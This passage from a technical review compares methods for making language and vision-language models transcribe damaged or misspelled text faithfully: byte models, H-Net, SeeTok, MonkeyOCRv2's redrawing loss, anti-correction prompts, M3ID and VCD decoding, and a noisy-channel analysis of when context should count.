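The researchers tested their 8-billion-parameter byte model on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the right continuation of a text from four options. They damaged the text in five ways, such as deleting 10 percent of the characters or putting everything in capitals. The byte model scored 8 points higher on average than a token model trained on the same data. It also scored higher than Llama 3.1, which was trained on about 16 times as much text. When prompted to swap "h" and "a" in "that", the byte model output "taht", while the Llama 3 model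 output "that".

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduces H-Net, which learns where to divide text as part of its training. It mostly cuts at spaces and around the first letters of words, and it often still cuts between words when the text has no spaces. The table compares it with a token model trained on the same text with the same computing budget. Neither model trained on noisy text. Guessing would score 25 percent.

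| HellaSwag text | Token model | H-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| Capitals with a space after each letter | 31.6 | 31.1 |
| 10% of characters deleted | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Random capitals | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| Some letters repeated | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| All capitals | 43.0 | 61.7 |

About four fifths of H-Net's advantage on noisy text comes from the two kinds of noise that change only capitalization. When a tenth of the characters are deleted, H-Net still scores less than 10 points above chance.

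The study also reports a robustness score, which matches the relative gain with a floor of 25 percent. H-Net scores 42.8 and the token model 22.2. This score can mislead, because a model with low accuracy on clean text has little accuracy to lose. In a smaller version of the comparison, LlamaByte, a plain byte model without chunks, scored 36.9 against 20.2 for the token model, but its accuracy on noisy text was no better (30.7 against 30.9 percent). LlamaByte scored higher only because its accuracy on clean text was 40.5 percent, 14 points lower than the token model's.

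In the matched comparison, H-Net's robustness came with no loss of accuracy on clean text. Converting an existing model to read bytes is harder. A Byte Latent Transformer built from Llama 3.1 scored 63.7 on MMLU, close to the original's 66.3, but only 66.6 on a set of easy science questions where the original scored 83.4. According to the Byte Latent Transformer paper, software for byte models also may not yet run as fast as software for token models.

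Development has continued in 2026 with *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* and other designs. The byte model in *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) averaged 29.0 percent accuracy on clean and damaged HellaSwag, compared with 27.7 percent for a standard model. Both scores are so close to chance that the difference means little.

These tests all measure accuracy on noisy text, and they show that byte models have better access to the letters. Byte models probably rely less on context as a result, but the tests don't show this because none of them also removed the context.

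### Reading text as a picture

In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) use no text tokens in the input. Their method, SeeTok, turns a typed question into an image and gives it to a vision-language model, so a typo changes a few strokes instead of a whole sequence of tokens. These models can read text in images but have rarely been given instructions in that form, so the researchers trained small add-on layers on 658,000 examples.

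The input shrinks to less than a quarter of its length in tokens, which cuts computation by 70.5 percent. But accuracy drops on questions that need knowledge. Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 61.9 on MMLU with ordinary text, 32.3 with images before the extra training and 52.5 after it.

SeeTok lost fewer points on MMLU than the token version under every kind of noise, including typos, look-alike letters, synonym replacement and word deletion. But it started 9 points lower, so it had less accuracy to lose. Replacing or deleting words leaves the remaining letters clean, so better reading of letter shapes can't explain its smaller drops in those two cases.

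The researchers also measured how similar a damaged sentence's representation was to the original's. For a version of "Human mind does not read every letter by itself" with the inner letters scrambled, the similarity was 0.60 with tokens and 0.88 with images. The higher similarity should help a model understand the sentence, but it could hurt transcription, because in the tests by Lee and colleagues nearly all the rewritten words were among those whose representation stayed closest to the clean word. Image input also made SeeTok only slightly better at unscrambling words. It solved 12.5 percent of 3,200 items, compared with 10.9 percent for the token version.

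### Teaching the image encoder to redraw the page

When a model learns to read images only by producing the right text, its encoder can afford to lose fine strokes, since the language model can often guess the word without them. Liu and colleagues closed this loophole in MonkeyOCRv2 by giving the encoder another task. One network writes out the text from the encoder's output while another redraws the image, and training minimises the sum of their errors:

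$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{3HW}\,\lVert \hat{I} - I \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the original image, $\hat{I}$ is the redrawn one, $H$ and $W$ are the height and width in pixels, and 3 is the number of color channels. The weight $\lambda$ is 1. A missing stroke now adds to the error even if the output text is correct. The researchers discard the redrawing network after training, so it adds no computation when the model is in use.

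At the lowest resolution tested (448), redrawing roughly halved the accuracy gap between coherent and scrambled text. Accuracy rose by 16.7 points on scrambled text and only 2.7 points on coherent text, so the gap shrank mainly because the model read better without help from context.

The method matters only when the image is poor. At resolution 1288, the version without redrawing already read 99.7 percent of the shuffled text correctly. On normal text, the gain from redrawing was 1.0 point at resolution 616 and 2.6 points at 504.

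Redrawing did less to stop the model from correcting words. In CHAOS-Bench, another test, each page has two or three words with one character changed, and the score is the percentage of these words that a model copies faithfully. MonkeyOCRv2 scored 12.1 percent without redrawing and 14.7 percent with it. A version with a larger encoder had the highest score, 17.9 percent. The best competitor scored 14.2 percent, and the other five scored between 3.0 and 6.3 percent.

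These results are hard to reconcile with FaithC4, the test by Lee and colleagues, in which most systems misread only a few percent of the damaged words. MinerU2.5-Pro copied only 6.3 percent of the altered words in CHAOS-Bench, yet it misread just 1.2 percent of the scrambled words in FaithC4. A word with one changed letter is closer to a real word than a scramble is, so models are more likely to correct it, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. The two tests may use very different pages or count errors differently.

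### Telling the model not to correct

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Lee and colleagues told two models that the page might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and that they should transcribe everything exactly and "not correct or fix any words". They report that this cut the extra errors caused by damaged text by roughly 30 to 50 percent.

Part of that reduction comes from a higher starting error rate, because the instruction also made the models worse on clean pages. The table shows the total word error rate in percent, which is the clean error rate plus the extra errors.

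| Page | Qwen3-VL-4B, normal prompt | Qwen3-VL-4B, told not to correct | Qwen3.5-4B, normal prompt | Qwen3.5-4B, told not to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Scrambled words | 2.33 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.38 |
| Look-alikes | 2.34 | 1.99 | 1.88 | 1.44 |
| Random letters | 1.98 | 1.79 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The instruction reduced total errors on damaged pages by 10 to 26 percent. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it adds 0.37 points of error on a clean page and removes 0.60 on a page with scrambled words, so it reduces total errors only if more than about 38 percent of the pages are damaged that badly. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold is about 20 percent. An archivist might still accept the extra errors, since a small slip is easier to spot than a silent correction.

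It is uncertain how much the instruction increases errors on clean pages. When Lee and colleagues ran it with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages was back at 0.29 percent, even though the model wrote no reasoning. Chance or the format of the prompt may therefore explain some of the rise to 0.66 percent. Switching reasoning on made little difference to the errors on damaged pages.

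A more drastic option is to have one system transcribe the page and a language model work only from the transcript. In Lee and colleagues' test on product codes, systems of this kind had a median score of 93.5, compared with 68.6 for models that read the page and picked out the codes in one step. Conventional OCR is the least prone to guessing, but Tesseract's 40 percent error rate on clean Korean pages shows how much accuracy a user may lose.

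### Favoring words that the image supports

Other methods leave the model and the prompt alone and change how it picks each output token. M3ID, which Favero and colleagues proposed in 2024, computes the probability of every possible next token twice, once with the image ($p$) and once without it ($q$). It then ranks the tokens by

$$\text{score} = \frac{p^{\,1+w}}{q^{\,w}}$$

A token scores well if the image made it much more probable than the text alone did. Suppose a page clearly shows "a letter form my mother", and a model leans toward "from". With $w$ at 0.5, the scores for three invented candidates are:

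| Next word | Probability with image | Probability without image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| from | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| form | 0.39 | 0.0001 | 24.4 |
| farm | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1.0 |

"Form" now has the highest score by a wide margin. But "farm" also scores higher than "from", although the model gave it only a 1 percent chance with the page as input. The division favors any word that the text makes very unlikely, including misreadings.

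Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses the same formula, but $q$ comes from a copy of the image obscured by random noise. VCD avoids the "farm" problem by discarding every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of one tenth, as in the Greek and Arabic study by Karamolegkou and colleagues, "farm" would need a probability of at least 0.06 to be kept.

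The noisy-channel rule shows what M3ID does. If the model combines context and letters as the rule prescribes, $p$ is proportional to the context factor times the letter factor, and $q$ is the context factor alone. The score is then proportional to

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{image} \mid \text{word})^{\,1+w}$$

M3ID leaves the context in place and counts the evidence from the image one and a half times. This is a sensible correction for a model that gives the image too little weight, but it makes a model that already weighs the image correctly rely on it too much.

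Karamolegkou and colleagues tried both methods on scans of old books. The table shows the change in median character error rate, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Model | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.25 | −2.95 |
| VCD | Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.13 | −0.50 |
| M3ID | Qwen3-VL-2B | −1.06 | +7.76 |
| M3ID | Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.73 | +2.91 |

M3ID improved results in Greek but worsened them in Arabic, while VCD improved results in Arabic and made no significant difference in Greek. For olmOCR, neither method significantly improved any results, and VCD significantly worsened those in Greek.

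Part of the reversal may come from the models transcribing whole pages in Greek but single lines in Arabic. In Greek they had much more of their own output to guess from, so a method that counters such guessing had more to correct. That doesn't explain why VCD showed the opposite pattern. With only two languages and three models tested, nobody can yet predict where either method will help, so users would have to test both on their own documents. Both methods also need an extra run of the model for every token, and access to probabilities that many commercial services don't provide.

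Restricting the output to the target script worked worse. When Karamolegkou and colleagues blocked every token with characters outside that script, the median error rate in Greek rose by 12 to 75 points. The error rate in Arabic hardly changed for four of the models, but DeepSeek-OCR's rose by 79 points.

### When context should count

Reducing a model's reliance on context is the wrong aim when characters are faint or missing. At resolution 448, MonkeyOCRv2 with redrawing read normal text about 15 points better than shuffled text. Most of that difference comes from the model using context to recover what the image had lost, and a user with a poor scan of an ordinary letter would want to keep that ability. For another document reader, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, the gap between normal and shuffled text was 3.6 points at full resolution and 31.0 at the lowest. Liu and colleagues interpret the wider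 gap as a sign that the model depends more on context when the image is poor, which is also what a good reader should do.

Adding context can also do harm. Karamolegkou and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B correct finished transcriptions without seeing the page, relying only on the language. This significantly improved the output of four of seven systems in Greek but significantly worsened that of six of seven in Arabic. The most accurate Arabic system, Kraken, was harmed most. Its median error rate rose by 4.5 points from about 3, with 185 lines improved and 2,298 worsened.

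An ideal reader would decide word by word, according to how clear the print is. For a transcriber choosing between "form" and "from", the noisy-channel rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{form} \mid \text{ink, context})}{P(\text{from} \mid \text{ink, context})} = \frac{P(\text{form} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{from} \mid \text{context})} \times \frac{P(\text{ink} \mid \text{form})}{P(\text{ink} \mid \text{from})}$$

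The context factor has to allow for typos. In the example of the letter from a mother, the writer means "from" 9,800 times as often as "form", but mistypes "from" as "form" once in a thousand times. The page will therefore show "from" only about 900 times as often as "form". With a prior learned from edited prose, the odds would be 9,800 to 1, and a model would need ten times as much evidence from the ink to read the word as "form".

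The ink factor depends on the print. The table uses invented values for a page that really does say "form".

| Print | How many times better the ink fits "form" | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1,000,000 | 1,100 to 1 for "form" |
| Blurred | 1,000 | About even |
| Smudged | 10 | 90 to 1 for "from" |

The same reader copies the typo when the print is sharp and relies on context when it is smudged. It gets the smudged word wrong here, but it would be right far more often than not. When the print is smudged, the reader should mark the word as uncertain instead of choosing.

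M3ID can't adjust to how clear the next word is, because its weight depends only on how many tokens the model has written and peaks after about 20. Redrawing comes closer, since it improves the evidence from the ink and leaves the context available for words that are hard to see. In a serial number, context makes every digit about equally likely, so a reader who can't make out a digit has no basis for a guess and should leave a blank.
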